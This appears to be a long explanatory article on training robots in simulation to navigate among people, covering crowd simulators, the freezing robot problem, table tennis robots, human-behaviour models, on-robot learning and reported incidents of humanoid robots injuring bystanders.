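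A second set of tests by Van Der Meer and colleagues suggests that the pedestrians prevented many collisions by avoiding the robot. The researchers put 12 controllers into an open space with walking people and with stationary figures of the same size. All 12 hit a walking person in less than 0.1% of runs, but one of them, an early learned policy called CADRL, hit a stationary figure in 36.3%. Part of the reason is that the software supplying CADRL with people's positions sometimes missed those who stood still. Even so, CADRL probably hit so few walking people because they moved out of its way.

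Xu and colleagues kept their robot invisible to the simulated pedestrians in the tests too, and their best policy collided in 15% of episodes. They used a different simulator, robot and crowd, so the gap between 15% and the figures above doesn't measure how much pedestrians reduce collisions by avoiding the robot. But an invisible robot is the harder test, and it is closer to a corridor full of people looking at their phones.

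### The freezing robot problem

A robot may be unable to move if its planner assumes that people won't cooperate with it. Trautman and Krause described this *freezing robot problem* in 2010. The planner predicts where each person could be over the next few seconds, and the range of possible positions widens the further ahead it predicts. In a dense crowd, the predicted positions soon cover all the ways forward, so the planner rejects every route and the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

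Suppose the delivery robot rejects any path with more than a 5% chance of a collision, and each person it passes adds an independent risk of 2%. The robot accepts a path past two people, which has a risk of 4.0%, but rejects a path past three, which has a risk of 5.9%. If every route to the door leads past at least three people, the robot stays where it is, although no single person would have stopped it.

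Trautman and Krause argued that a robot that assumed nobody would make room could freeze in a crowd even if it predicted each person's path perfectly. People get through crowds because others shift slightly to let them pass, so a gap may open only once someone starts moving towards it. Trautman and Krause proposed predicting the robot's and the people's movements jointly.

Ghost mode trains the robot on the same assumption that they criticised. A robot learns to push if its simulated people always make room, and it could learn to wait forever or take long detours if they never do.

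The planners in the table do seem to freeze. Van Der Meer and colleagues observed that DRA-MPPI failed when its uncertainty about people's positions grew so large that every path it sampled looked dangerous. Vaglio and colleagues found that the dynamic window approach stood still 64.5% of the time when someone was close in front, twice as often as their own policy. It also ran out of time in a fifth of its runs, which suggests that it wasn't simply giving way to people. Some of those timeouts had another cause, since a planner that looks only a short way ahead can also get stuck behind a wall.

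Learned policies can freeze as well. When Xu and colleagues trained their network only on crowds in which everyone crosses a circle to the opposite side, it learned to wait until the people had gone and then drive to the goal. Waiting was safe and had little downside because the simulated crowd always cleared. When the researchers then varied the pedestrians' starting points, destinations and speeds, standing still became risky and the policy began to move among people.

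By contrast, the two policies trained in ghost mode rarely ran out of time, so the feared drawback was small in these tests. Both teams reward progress towards the goal, and Vaglio and colleagues also penalise every step and running out of time. The crowds were also moderate. Van Der Meer and colleagues trained with five people and tested with at most ten, which leaves more room than a station platform at rush hour. Neither result shows what these policies would do where the robot can move forward only by relying on someone to step aside.

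### Escapes that no real robot could make

A robot can also learn to depend on how its own body moves in the simulator. SARL, a policy published in 2019 that many later papers use as a baseline, learned to weight nearby pedestrians by importance. Its simulator lets the robot change to any speed and direction instantly. Xu and colleagues tested a trained SARL policy with and without limits on acceleration, running 500 episodes for each condition with five pedestrians who could not see the robot.

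| Policy | Acceleration limits | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARL | None | 99% | 1% |
| SARL | In testing only | 52% | 48% |
| SARL's network with the new training method | In training and testing | 77% | 22% |
| KinematicRL | In training and testing | 84% | 15% |

SARL's success rate fell from 99% to 52%. The 47% loss of success given in the paper's text is this drop in percentage points.

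The limits let a robot change its speed by at most 0.3 metres per second each second, so a robot moving at one metre per second needs 3.3 seconds and 1.7 metres to stop. SARL, however, had learned to stop or swerve within a single quarter-second step, so it could avoid collisions at the last moment without keeping its distance from people. Without the limits, SARL spent 10% of its time inside people's comfort zones, compared with 3% for KinematicRL.

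The test shows that a 99% success rate among simulated pedestrians can depend almost entirely on movements that a real machine cannot make. A limit of 0.3 is low, though, and the success rate of a robot with stronger brakes would probably fall less. The test is also a simulation, so it does not show how often SARL would hit real people.

KinematicRL avoids this by choosing accelerations instead of speeds, so every command stays within the limits. It first learns to imitate a conventional planner that also stays within them, then improves through RL. It still collided in about one episode in seven, and Xu and colleagues list explicit safety guarantees as a next step.

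### More lifelike people, or real ones

Xia and colleagues' simulator replaces the hand-written rules with two trained networks. The first uses each person's past movement, the movements of their neighbours and a map to plan that person's path for the next five seconds. The second moves the body's 24 joints along the path, in a style learned from 2,848 clips of recorded human motion.

With the same body controller, simulated people who followed the learned paths reached their targets 88.7% of the time, compared with 74.2% for those who followed social forces. They also collided with each other less than half as often. Their poses covered 92% of 50 typical postures in the recordings, while those of the people built into a standard simulator covered 34%.

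These simulated people look and walk more like real ones, which should help a robot that relies on cameras. The robot in this work estimates which way people's bodies are facing to judge where they are about to go. But the measurements barely cover how people respond to a robot. Simulated people who are better at avoiding collisions may even be more forgiving to train with. Jiang and colleagues tested whether training with more lifelike people also produces better robots.

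Xia and colleagues report that their policy transferred to a real robot without fine-tuning. In demonstrations in a school corridor and a crowded lobby, the robot made room for oncoming pedestrians and steered out of a tight spot. These two runs show that transfer is possible, but not how much the lifelike simulated pedestrians contributed to it.

*RANGER* (Pang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same simulator but returns to ORCA to control the pedestrians. Its policy first imitates 94 kilometres of simulated driving and then improves through RL. ORCA also steered the robot in 60% of the demonstrations, a learned policy in 30% and a human operator in the rest. In much of the training data, the robot and the pedestrians therefore shared the work of avoiding each other according to the same rule, which real pedestrians do not necessarily follow.

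In 600 simulated episodes, the finished policy reached its goal 63.3% of the time and hit a pedestrian 14.7% of the time. Before the RL stage, it hit a pedestrian in 25.0% of episodes. The collision rate was 7% in a sparsely populated warehouse and 20% in a crowded office.

The robot proposes 16 paths at a time and picks one using a network that estimates collision risk. That network was trained by comparing possible paths with the routes people took in the recorded data, which assumes they would have walked the same way whatever the robot did. Pang and colleagues leave modeling how people respond to the robot's path to future work. The joint prediction that Trautman and Krause called for includes that response.

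Han and colleagues train their robot without simulated people. On a campus, a conventional controller drove the robot along a set path, often with 5 to 30 people around it, and a human operator took over when needed. A network then learned to copy the recorded driving, so nobody had to write a rule for how pedestrians behave or a reward for treating them well.

Because 73% of the recorded actions were plain path following, a network could copy most of them correctly while ignoring people. To counter this, the researchers gave the network much less capacity for representing the path than for representing people. They also mirrored the recordings to double the data and regularly nudged the network's weights towards random values so that it kept learning. With all the changes, the success rate rose from 27.8% to 98.1% on the same data.

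Those two figures come from 108 simulated episodes with ORCA pedestrians, a third of whom kept a much smaller safety margin to imitate distracted or pushy people. The policy coped with ORCA pedestrians without having trained on them, but the 98.1% figure doesn't measure how often it avoids real people. The recordings are also limited, because the people in them were responding to a robot supervised by a careful operator. If the policy makes a mistake the operator would never have made, it has no example of how people react, unless it keeps learning among them.

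All six works also put their robots among real people, but on a much smaller scale than in simulation.

| Work | Real runs with people | What the work reports about them |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | One scene with four people, two of them cooperative | The robot got past all four |
| Vaglio and colleagues | "Several experiments" with five or six people | The robot drove between waypoints, stopping only as a last resort |
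| Van Der Meer and colleagues | Demonstrations on two kinds of robot | Videos and computing time |
| Xia and colleagues | One route in each of two places | Paths and snapshots |
| Pang and colleagues | Four kinds of encounter, each compared with an older policy | Paths and images of both robots |
| Han and colleagues | Controlled trials and a food court at lunch hour | Measurements from the trials, a description of the food court |

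Like the staged *FlashNav* scenes, most of these runs show that a robot can get past people, without measuring how often it fails to.

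## Training with people who respond to the robot

To model how people make room for the delivery robot, engineers need recordings of people meeting it. They can't make those recordings until the robot can drive among people, and it can't learn to do that in a simulator without realistic people. Recordings of people walking past each other are not a substitute, because nobody in them is reacting to a robot.

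Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022), in *i-Sim2Real*, call this a "chicken and egg problem". Han and colleagues got around it on their campus by using a conventional controller and a human supervisor to collect the first data. Abeyruwan and colleagues, at Google, started with a very crude model of human behaviour, then improved the model and the robot in turn. Their robot played table tennis with a person, and the two tried to keep each rally going as long as possible.

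### The loop between simulator and table

First, a player hits balls across the table while the robot does nothing. The engineers fit a model to these shots and train a policy in simulation to return balls drawn from the model. They then move the policy to the real robot, an industrial arm on rails, where it continues learning while the same player rallies with it. The engineers add the player's shots from these sessions to the data, refit the model, and resume training the policy in simulation. They ran three such rounds. By the third, the model was changing much less than it had between the first and the second.

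The human behaviour model consists of 16 numbers. Twelve are the lowest and highest values of the ball's starting position and velocity, each in three dimensions. The other four define the area where the ball lands on the robot's side. The simulator picks each ball at random from these ranges, with every value equally likely.

This model is non-reactive, because each simulated ball is independent of the robot's last shot. The robot's play affects the model only between rounds. If the robot starts returning the ball faster, the player's replies change, and so do the ranges in the next model. The method therefore captures the results of people's adaptation without modelling how they adapt.

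### Results with five players

Five non-professional players, four of whom co-wrote the paper, each spent about 20 hours training their own robot policies. The main comparison was with a policy that trained in simulation once and then spent the same total time learning on the real robot. Players did not know which policy they were facing in the tests.

The policies trained in rounds averaged 22 hits per rally, and their longest rally was 150 hits. Their rallies were about 70% longer than the single-round policies' for beginners and 175% longer for intermediate players. For the one advanced player, the single-round policy did far better. The gain over all five players was only about 9%, partly because the advanced player's long rallies weigh heavily in the average.

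Abeyruwan and colleagues suggest that the robot trained with the advanced player had learned to open with fast topspin shots. The player hit them back even faster, and the robot then sent the ball off the far end of the table. The simulator did not include spin, so the robot could learn about it only during fine-tuning. This explanation remains a guess because the study had only one advanced player and one training run per method.

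Most of the gain probably came from the better human model. The researchers trained a new policy in simulation on the human model from the last round, then gave it only 35% of the usual time on the real robot. With beginners and intermediates, it did about as well as the policy that had gone through all three rounds. The second and third rounds of simulated training even made rallies noticeably shorter, until fine-tuning made up the loss.

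The policies trained in rounds also performed better with new players. When people who had not trained a policy played against it, it kept about 70% of its performance, compared with 30% for the single-round version. This matters for a robot in a public building, because most people it meets will not have been in its training data. However, the new players in this test came from the same group of five players.

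These figures measure rally length, not safety. If every hit is equally likely to fail, an average of 22 successful hits means about one in 23 fails. In table tennis, a failed hit loses a point or means restarting with a new ball. The player stands at the other end of the table, out of the arm's way, so the first crude policy could make its mistakes without hurting anyone.

### Where the loop could settle in a corridor

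The same loop could run with the delivery robot, but it might settle on bad behaviour. If, as before, the robot loses 3 points for waiting for someone and 1,000 for hitting them, driving on scores better on average than waiting when fewer than 3 people in 1,000 fail to move aside.

If the first policy is pushy, people in the building may learn to jump out of the robot's way, until only 1 in 1,000 doesn't move. The engineers record this and refit their model. In the new simulator, the robot loses an average of 1 point per encounter by driving on, so training produces another pushy policy. If the first policy always waits, people may stop making room for the robot. Once 1 in 20 stays put, the robot loses an average of 50 points by driving on, so the next policy waits too.

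In both cases the human model stops changing from one round to the next, which is the sign of convergence that Abeyruwan and colleagues looked for. Convergence shows only that the robot and the people have got used to each other, and the pushy robot still hits someone once in every 1,000 encounters.

### Copies of the robot as partners

Another way to avoid the circularity is *self-play*, in which the robot trains with copies of itself. The copies react to everything the robot does, and nobody has to record people.

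Carroll and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soups quickly. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves and much worse with people. The researchers also trained an agent alongside a model that imitated recorded human players. This agent did better with people than the self-play agents did, even though the model imitated people fairly poorly.

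A self-play agent trains with copies of itself, so it learns to rely on its partner having the same habits. Suppose two copies of the delivery robot practise passing each other in a narrow corridor. They get 1 point if both keep left or both keep right, and nothing if they block each other. Training may settle on either side, since both give a perfect score. If it settles on left and 90% of the people in the building keep right, the robot will get past only one person in ten.

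In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect strategy guarantees a minimum result against every opponent, and an opponent's mistakes can only improve that result. Carroll and colleagues pointed out that cooperation offers no such guarantee. Sharing a corridor is mostly cooperation, so a robot's success against people in a competitive game is weak evidence about how it would behave in a corridor with them.

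Later work made the simulated partners more varied. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues trained a set of self-play agents from different random starting points and kept earlier, less skilled versions of each. They then trained a new agent to work with all of them. In Overcooked, the new agent did better with people than a self-play agent or one trained with a model of human players, and its training used no human data. Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a generative model on a collection of partners, simulated or human, and used it to produce new partners with a wider range of styles. Training with these partners also improved scores with real players.

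These results weaken the claim that a robot must train on human data, at least in a small kitchen with a few possible actions. A varied set of agents will include some that keep left and some that keep right, but it may not include one that stops to read a message, because every agent was trained to do the task well.

### Table tennis robots since 2022

Research on table tennis robots has moved from cooperative rallies to matches. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Hitter to Player*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in three stages. It first learned to return set balls to a chosen spot. It then played rallies against an earlier version of itself, which exposed it to the kinds of balls that arise in play. Finally, the researchers froze its movement skills and used self-play to train a separate policy that chooses where to aim.

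In simulation, this aiming policy won 73% of points against a version of the robot that always aimed away from its opponent, and 89% against one that always aimed for the centre. The real robot, which had trained only with copies of itself, then played complete 11-point games against a recreational player. This fits the argument that self-play carries over better to competition.

Ace, a robot arm built by Sony AI, plays at a much higher level. It won three of five matches against elite players in April 2025, according to heise's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026 Ace won matches against seven of the eight professionals it faced. Five of the nine sessions were internal tests without outside umpires.

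Ace's simulated training included self-play (Popular Science, *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*), but it also depended on data from people. For the 2026 matches, the engineers added shots from the earlier matches and from internal games against professionals. According to Sony AI, Ace has to play increasingly strong players to collect data on how they play. The same circularity therefore occurs at each level of skill, and the solution is again to alternate between training and play.

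One of the professionals, the Olympic silver medallist Miu Hirano, said she usually guesses at her opponent's mood and attacks harder when they seem discouraged, but could not do this against Ace. A model built from matches between people would include these tactics, although players may drop them when they face a machine.

People also adapt in ways that make the robot look more capable than it is. In August 2026, the Olympic champion Ding Ning played a 20-exchange rally with a humanoid at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. The leader of one of the competing teams told the newspaper 新京报, in *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026), that Ding was feeding the robot balls to keep the rally going. Even so, her balls landed much further to each side than those the system handled well in training, and the robot surprised the team leader by taking large steps to reach them. Abeyruwan and colleagues warn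 that rally length can be a misleading measure for the same reason, because an expert can produce long rallies by placing every ball where the robot can return it.

Human partners now supply a lot of training data. Some members of Tsinghua University's team played table tennis against their robot for six or seven hours a day, wearing motion-capture suits that recorded their movements, 北京日报 reports in *不到一个月从“小白”到“高手” 人形机器人这样打好乒乓球* (2026).

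None of this required the robots to be safe at close range. The humanoids at the Games had no cameras of their own and relied on ten mounted around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). A motion-capture system gives Dong and colleagues' robot its opponent's location as two coordinates on the floor, which the robot uses only to decide where to aim. Those coordinates would not change if a spectator walked up to the robot's side of the table.

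### Lifelike partners and useful partners

Engineers who have recordings of people still have to choose which model to fit to them. They usually prefer the one that behaves most like the people recorded. Jiang and colleagues tested whether that model also produces the best robot.

The researchers built eight models of drivers from recordings of German motorways and six models of a person handing over an object. The handover models were two simple rules for hand movement, one method that reproduces recorded movements with variations (DMP), and three neural networks. Only the neural networks responded to the taker's hand. The table shows how the simulated drivers behaved.

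| Driver model | Type | Runs with a crash | Runs leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps | Rule | 0% | 0% |
| Krauß | Rule | 0% | 0% |
| IDM | Rule | 0.06% | 0% |
| MLP | Neural network | 63% | 75% |
| MDN | Neural network | 49% | 41% |
| Attention | Neural network | 45% | 5% |
| Unif | Random acceleration | 91% | 52% |
| Unif-W | Random, with wider swerves | 98% | 87% |

The researchers trained a separate policy with each model, repeating the training from three random starting points. They tested every policy with every model for the same task, a procedure called cross-evaluation. To make the tests fairer, they tested only with second copies of the models, which they had fitted to different recordings. A policy's overall score is its average reward across the test models.

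They also scored each model's realism in six ways, most of them with several different summaries of the movements. For each score, they picked the model it rated highest and calculated the *regret* of training with that model:

regret = (R_best − R_chosen) / (R_best − R_worst)

R_best and R_worst are the overall scores of the best and worst policies, and R_chosen is the score of the policy trained with the chosen model. If the best policy scores 25, the worst 15 and the chosen one 20, the regret is 0.5. A regret of 0 means the model chosen by realism score was the best training partner, and 1 means it was the worst.

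| Realism score | What it compares | Regret, driving | Regret, handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | Overall distributions of real and simulated movements | 0.00 to 0.85 | 1.00 every time |
| Density | How closely simulated movements cluster around real ones | 0.01 to 0.85 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Coverage | Share of real movements with a simulated one nearby | 0.00 to 0.61 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
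| Pairwise-distance gap | How far apart the movements are from each other | 0.01 to 0.85 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| Similarity gap | How close each movement is to its nearest real match | 0.00 to 0.85 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| Average feature difference | Measured features, such as speed and acceleration | 0.00 | 1.00 |

No score was reliable in both tasks. Choosing the partner by density worked well for handovers, but for driving it could give a nearly ideal partner or a very bad one, depending on how the researchers summarised the movements. Choosing by average feature difference gave an excellent partner for driving but the worst one for handovers.

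The model that scored as most realistic did not always produce the best robot. In the handover task, DMP was the most realistic model by average feature difference, and its movements also looked human to the researchers, but the robot trained with it came last. In the driving task, the MLP model scored best on the same measure, even though its cars crashed in 63% of runs, and the policy trained with it was the best or very close to it.

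Part of the driving result may come from how Jiang and colleagues calculated the overall score. The score gives equal weight to all eight test models, and five of them crash in at least 44% of runs. This gives an advantage to a policy that practised among reckless drivers. The ranking could be different on a real motorway, where crashes are rare.

That objection does not explain another of their results. Among cars driven by the IDM rule, which almost never crash, the policy trained with IDM scored 26.9, and five policies trained with other models scored higher. So even when engineers know exactly how people will behave, training with that behaviour may not produce the best robot.

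All the tests took place in simulation, and the recordings contain no robots. The study can therefore compare training partners, but it can't show which model best predicts how someone treats a robot.

The handover task is also a poor test of safety. Each hand is a single point, and the robot succeeds when its hand comes within 20 centimetres of the giver's. The robot's reward is ten times the distance it closes, in metres, plus 10 for arriving. Starting from one metre away, it earns 18 before discounting, whether its hand arrives gently or at full speed.

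### Why training on the wrong distribution can help

With unlimited training and a network that could represent any policy, training on the true distribution of human behaviour would give the best possible results when the policy is tested on that distribution. But real training is limited. Jiang and colleagues trained their driving policies for only 40,000 steps, compared with the 300 million that Zakka and colleagues used for walking.

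Short training runs include few rare events. If 1 person in 1,000 fails to notice a delivery robot, a robot that trains on 10,000 encounters will meet about ten such people, which may be too few for it to learn to brake for them. If the engineers make 1 simulated person in 10 inattentive, the robot will meet about 1,000.

The robot will then act as if inattentive people were 100 times more common than they are. In the earlier example with two routes, this has the same effect as making the collision penalty 100 times larger. The robot will be too cautious and may take needless detours, but this is safer than underestimating how common inattentive people are.

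Difficult partners also put the robot into situations it would otherwise reach only through its own mistakes. A policy trained among drivers who always keep a safe distance may never practise recovering from a near miss. In Jiang and colleagues' driving tests, policies trained with the rule-based drivers generally scored badly among the neural-network drivers, while policies trained with the neural-network drivers still did fairly well among the rule-based ones. The researchers think the reckless neural-network drivers worked somewhat like adversarial training.

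More difficult training does not always produce better policies. The policies trained with the two random models did poorly, even though the cars in those models crashed the most. When other cars swerve at random, the robot can learn little from their recent movements and may crash even if it drives carefully. The pattern was also weaker in the handover task, where the two hands are trying to meet.

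The table tennis model has a similar bias. It draws balls evenly from the whole range a player produced, so extreme shots are more common in the simulator than in real rallies. Abeyruwan and colleagues list this as a limitation, but they suspect the wider range of balls helped their policies play with strangers.

For the delivery robot, this suggests starting with recorded behaviour and then adding more people who are hard to deal with, such as those who stop suddenly or don't look up. Engineers should then judge the result by testing the trained robot, because a realism score for the simulated people doesn't measure whether the robot learned to avoid people.

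### Learning on the real robot

The robot could also keep learning after it starts work. The case for this is that people behave differently from place to place, so no simulator can cover every building the robot might enter. *Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation* (Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) presents a method light enough to run on the robot's own computer.

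The robot begins with a fixed rule, the social force model, which it uses to steer itself. A neural network learns a correction, and the robot's velocity is the sum of the two:

velocity = rule's velocity + learned correction

The network has less to learn because it starts from a usable rule. It updates after each step using only that step, without storing past experience. In simulation with five pedestrians, the collision rate was 19.4% with the rule alone and 1.2% after 100,000 practice runs. When the pedestrians followed ORCA, the rate fell from 21.4% to 1.5%.

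For the real-world test, Nagahisa and colleagues first trained the robot in simulation with two pedestrians who made room for it. They then put it in a real room with two pedestrians who ignored it. The robot practised 100 times in that room with virtual pedestrians, whose positions the software supplied while the robot drove around an empty floor. The researchers considered it impractical to have real people walk in front of the robot for that long, so real people took part only in the tests before and after this practice.

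| Pedestrians in the test | Runs | Collisions before | Collisions after | Average time before | Average time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual | 50 | 44% | 18% | 6.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Real | 30 | 60% | 40% | 8.8 s | 9.0 s |

Before the extra practice, the robot tried to cross in front of pedestrians, which had worked with the cooperative ones in simulation, and it collided with real pedestrians in 18 of 30 runs. Afterwards, it more often waited for them to pass, which also explains the longer times.

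The improvement with virtual pedestrians is clear. Collisions with real people fell from 18 to 12, but with so few runs, a difference that large would occur by chance more than one time in ten. A robot that hits someone in 40% of runs is far from ready for a public building, even though these people were deliberately ignoring it.

The experiment is therefore better evidence for learning on a real machine than for learning among people. The robot could adjust to its own wheels and sensors, but a program still controlled how its practice partners moved. Abeyruwan and colleagues' robot did learn with real people, with a table between them and the robot to protect them.

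Without a table, the robot would learn about collisions by hitting people, which is too dangerous when collisions are common. If the collision rate had fallen steadily from 60% to 40% over 100 practice runs with real people, the robot would have hit someone about 50 times. When collisions are rare, learning from them is too slow. A robot that hits one person in 1,000 encounters has less than a 10% chance of even one collision in 100 encounters, so it would learn almost nothing about collisions from that many runs.

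A robot that keeps learning can also get worse. Nagahisa and colleagues argue that using only the latest data helps a robot adapt quickly to a changing crowd. But a robot that stores no past experience might become less cautious after several quiet weeks. In their simulations, two competing methods that also stored no experience sometimes collapsed during training, and their reward dropped to zero. The new method did not collapse in any of its five training runs for each type of pedestrian. If a collapse happened in a busy corridor, the robot would keep using the failed policy around people until someone noticed.

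Safety limits outside the learned controller could stop the robot before it touches anyone, but they would also remove the collisions it was supposed to learn from. Engineers could instead reduce the robot's reward each time a limit stops it, so that it learns from near misses.

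## Incidents near people and what they show

If the delivery robot hit someone, its engineers could replay the sensor data, check which policy was running and look up how they had trained it. Outsiders rarely have any of this information. Most public accounts of robots hitting people consist of a short video and a statement from someone with an interest in the outcome.

Interpreting each incident requires knowing what happened, who was nearby, what controller was running, whether it had trained in simulation, and who reported these details. They help determine whether any of the four omissions applies: the robot did not detect the person, training did not penalise harm, the simulated people were unlike real ones, or the robot was in an unfamiliar physical state.

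### Two H1 robots that thrashed while hanging

Two videos from 2025 each show a Unitree H1, a humanoid that is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms, thrashing while it hangs from a crane. The videos show different robots in different places, though they are easy to confuse.

The first video spread online in early May. *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?* (Ngo, 2025) describes two men watching the robot in what appears to be a test at a Chinese factory. The robot suddenly swings its arms and legs, knocks over equipment and forces the men back. One of them regains control by adjusting the support the robot hangs from.

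Nobody has established the cause. Ngo mentions preliminary reports of a coding error. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* cites a YouTube channel that noticed a tether holding the robot by its head and suggested that the controller may have reacted to the tether as if the robot were falling. The article also raises the possibility that a program did not run as expected. New Atlas had received no reply from Unitree.

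Fox News' *Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* turns the tether explanation into a conclusion reached by unnamed "investigators". Both articles also give the strength of the robot's joints as 365 pound-feet, which New Atlas equates with 360 newton metres. The correct conversion is about 266 pound-feet. Because they share this mistake, the two articles probably share a source, and Fox News does not independently confirm New Atlas's account.

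The second video was posted in July by Cix Liv of REK, a company developing fighting robots that people steer with virtual-reality headsets. An H1 nicknamed DeREK thrashes until the whole apparatus holding it crashes to the ground, narrowly missing the technicians (Ngo, 2025, *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*). Liv said this happened because "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground".

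In the July case, unlike the one in May, someone who was there has described the controller. Engineers train most such policies for humanoids in simulation, but Liv did not explain how this one was trained. Nobody has independently verified the clip. Liv asked viewers to make it go viral to help pay for repairs, and some of them suspected a publicity stunt.

If Liv's account is accurate, DeREK was in a physical state it had never trained in. Liv also called the episode human error, which is consistent with this because the operator's mistake was starting the policy in a situation it could not handle. The same explanation is plausible for the May robot, but it is a guess based on the footage.

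### How a balance policy could thrash in the air

What follows is an inference from how walking policies usually work. Neither event has produced public data from the robot that could confirm it.

Zakka and colleagues' walking policies have no input that directly indicates whether the feet are on the ground. A policy like that doesn't need one in training, because the ground is always there. It learns leg movements that correct a lean when the feet push against a floor.

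Suppose the robot leans forward by 5 degrees.

1. On the floor, the policy swings a leg forward to catch the fall. The foot lands, the floor pushes back, and the lean shrinks.
2. In the air, the foot lands on nothing. Swinging a leg forward from the hip also turns the upper body the opposite way, as when someone doing a sit-up folds in the middle, so the robot leans further forward.
3. The policy now receives a larger lean as input. In training, a larger lean called for a stronger movement, so it swings the leg harder and the lean grows again.
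4. The body also swings on its tether like a pendulum. When it swings past upright and leans backwards, the policy kicks the other way. Kicks that happen to match the rhythm of the swing add energy to it each time, as a child does on a playground swing.

A very simple model shows why the floor makes so much difference. If each correction multiplies the lean by a factor g, the lean after n corrections is:

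θₙ = gⁿθ₀

If each correction on the floor halves the lean, g is 0.5, and a 5-degree lean shrinks to 0.3 degrees after four corrections. If each correction in the air increases the lean by a fifth, g is 1.2, and the same lean grows to 10 degrees after four corrections and 31 after ten. By then the joints may be moving in combinations that never arose in training, and the network's commands may have little to do with balance. The movements stop growing when the motors reach their limits, which on an H1 are high enough to injure someone.

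But g does not have to be greater than 1. Friction absorbs energy, and a robot whose policy makes gentler corrections would move its legs for a while and then settle down. Fox News describes tethering as common practice at demonstrations, so if a tether alone could cause thrashing, videos of it should be common too. A slack tether that only catches falls leaves the feet on the floor, where the corrections work. If the mechanism is right, Liv's remark about the feet is the detail that matters.

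Engineers could test this by hanging a simulated H1 from its head and running the same policy. None of the articles mentions anyone doing so. Randomizing friction still leaves the robot on the ground, so some training attempts would have to start in the air. Alternatively, engineers could block the policy from running until sensors detect weight on the feet.

Nobody touched either robot before it began to thrash, but people could easily put one into the same state. If two workers lifted a humanoid by its shoulders to move it without first switching off its balance policy, they would be holding it when its corrections began to grow.

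### Kicks and blows at public shows

Most of the reported injuries involve robots used for entertainment. In China, humanoids dance and perform martial arts in museums, parks and shopping centres, often with children standing close by.

*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), from the magazine 中国新闻周刊, describes three of the incidents in the table below. *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026), from the business news service 第一财经, describes the fourth, and Lim's *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (2026) describes the fifth.

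| Date and place | What happened | Barrier | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, science museum in Xiangyang | A kick to the face cost a girl of five four teeth | None | 中国新闻周刊 |
| February 2026, shopping centre in Chengdu | A robot left its preset path and knocked over an elderly spectator, who had bruising | None | 中国新闻周刊 |
| March 2026, shopping centre in Linyi, Shandong | A robot's leg hit a boy during a martial arts sequence | A safety line, which the boy had crossed | 第一财经 |
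| March 2026, festival in Shanxi | A robot's arm hit and injured a child during a dance | Not reported | Lim |
| June 2026, amusement park in Ürümqi, Xinjiang | A spinning kick hit a boy in the abdomen | None | 中国新闻周刊 |

The only evidence for the Shanxi incident is a single sentence. It probably describes a separate event from the one in Linyi, because the accounts differ on the limb, the performance and the type of venue. But it could be a garbled version of the Linyi account, since both incidents happened in March and the two provinces have similar names in English.

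The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* dates the Ürümqi kick to 1 June and identifies the robot as "likely" a Unitree G1. It lists the cause as not established. The boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed but criticised the staff for reacting slowly, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*.

Other claims about this incident have weaker support. The subheading of *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) attributes to engineers the view that the robot was working "as intended", but the article quotes no engineer. Some reports give a figure for the force of the kick without a source. Prada cites only the turning force of the robot's joints. Calculating the force on the boy's body from that would also require knowing how fast the leg was moving, how much of the robot's mass was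 behind it and how long the contact lasted.

The Xiangyang case has the fullest public record, although the parties disagree about it. The girl's mother watched the museum's security footage and described it to 紫牛新闻 (*5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落*, 2026). In her account, a staff member steered the robot towards a ring of kindergarten children. It took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun, and its foot hit her daughter, who had been standing still.

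A museum official said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot incorrectly during a rehearsal that was not part of the visit. The mother replied that there had been no barrier and that the museum had earlier invited the public to dance with its robots. The family asked for the operator's training records, the robot's logs and an investigation report, but had received none of them when 紫牛新闻 published its account.

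The company running the show confirmed that Unitree made the robot. When a reporter asked whether anyone had modified the robot's software, the company said only that it provides operating services, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026). The family and the company have since settled.

### A remote control does not rule out a trained policy

The parents of the boy in Ürümqi said that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español. The controller's training could still have played a part in the kick, because an operator can press a button that selects "spinning kick" while a trained policy computes, many times a second, how to move every joint to keep the robot from falling.

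Engineers can produce such a routine by playing back a fixed list of joint positions or by training a policy to follow a recorded movement while keeping the robot balanced. A humanoid spinning on one leg probably needs a trained policy, like the movement-copying policies that Margolis and colleagues describe, which learn in simulation. The robots in the kicking incidents were therefore likely trained in a simulator, but none of the accounts confirms this.

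Even if a policy was running, these kicks are a different failure from the thrashing. The H1 robots moved in ways nobody had asked for, whereas the robots in Xiangyang, Linyi and Ürümqi seem to have performed the requested movement correctly, with a child in the way. Training the policy to be more robust to disturbances would not have helped, because the robot would then complete the kick more reliably after hitting someone.

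The kicks may have continued because the controller had no sensor data about the children. Many walking policies also work without sight of their surroundings. Or the controller may have had the data but no reason to use it, because training rewarded only an accurate kick. The videos don't show which was the case. If the controller had no data about people, its training almost certainly had no penalty for hitting them either, since engineers would have had little reason to add one.

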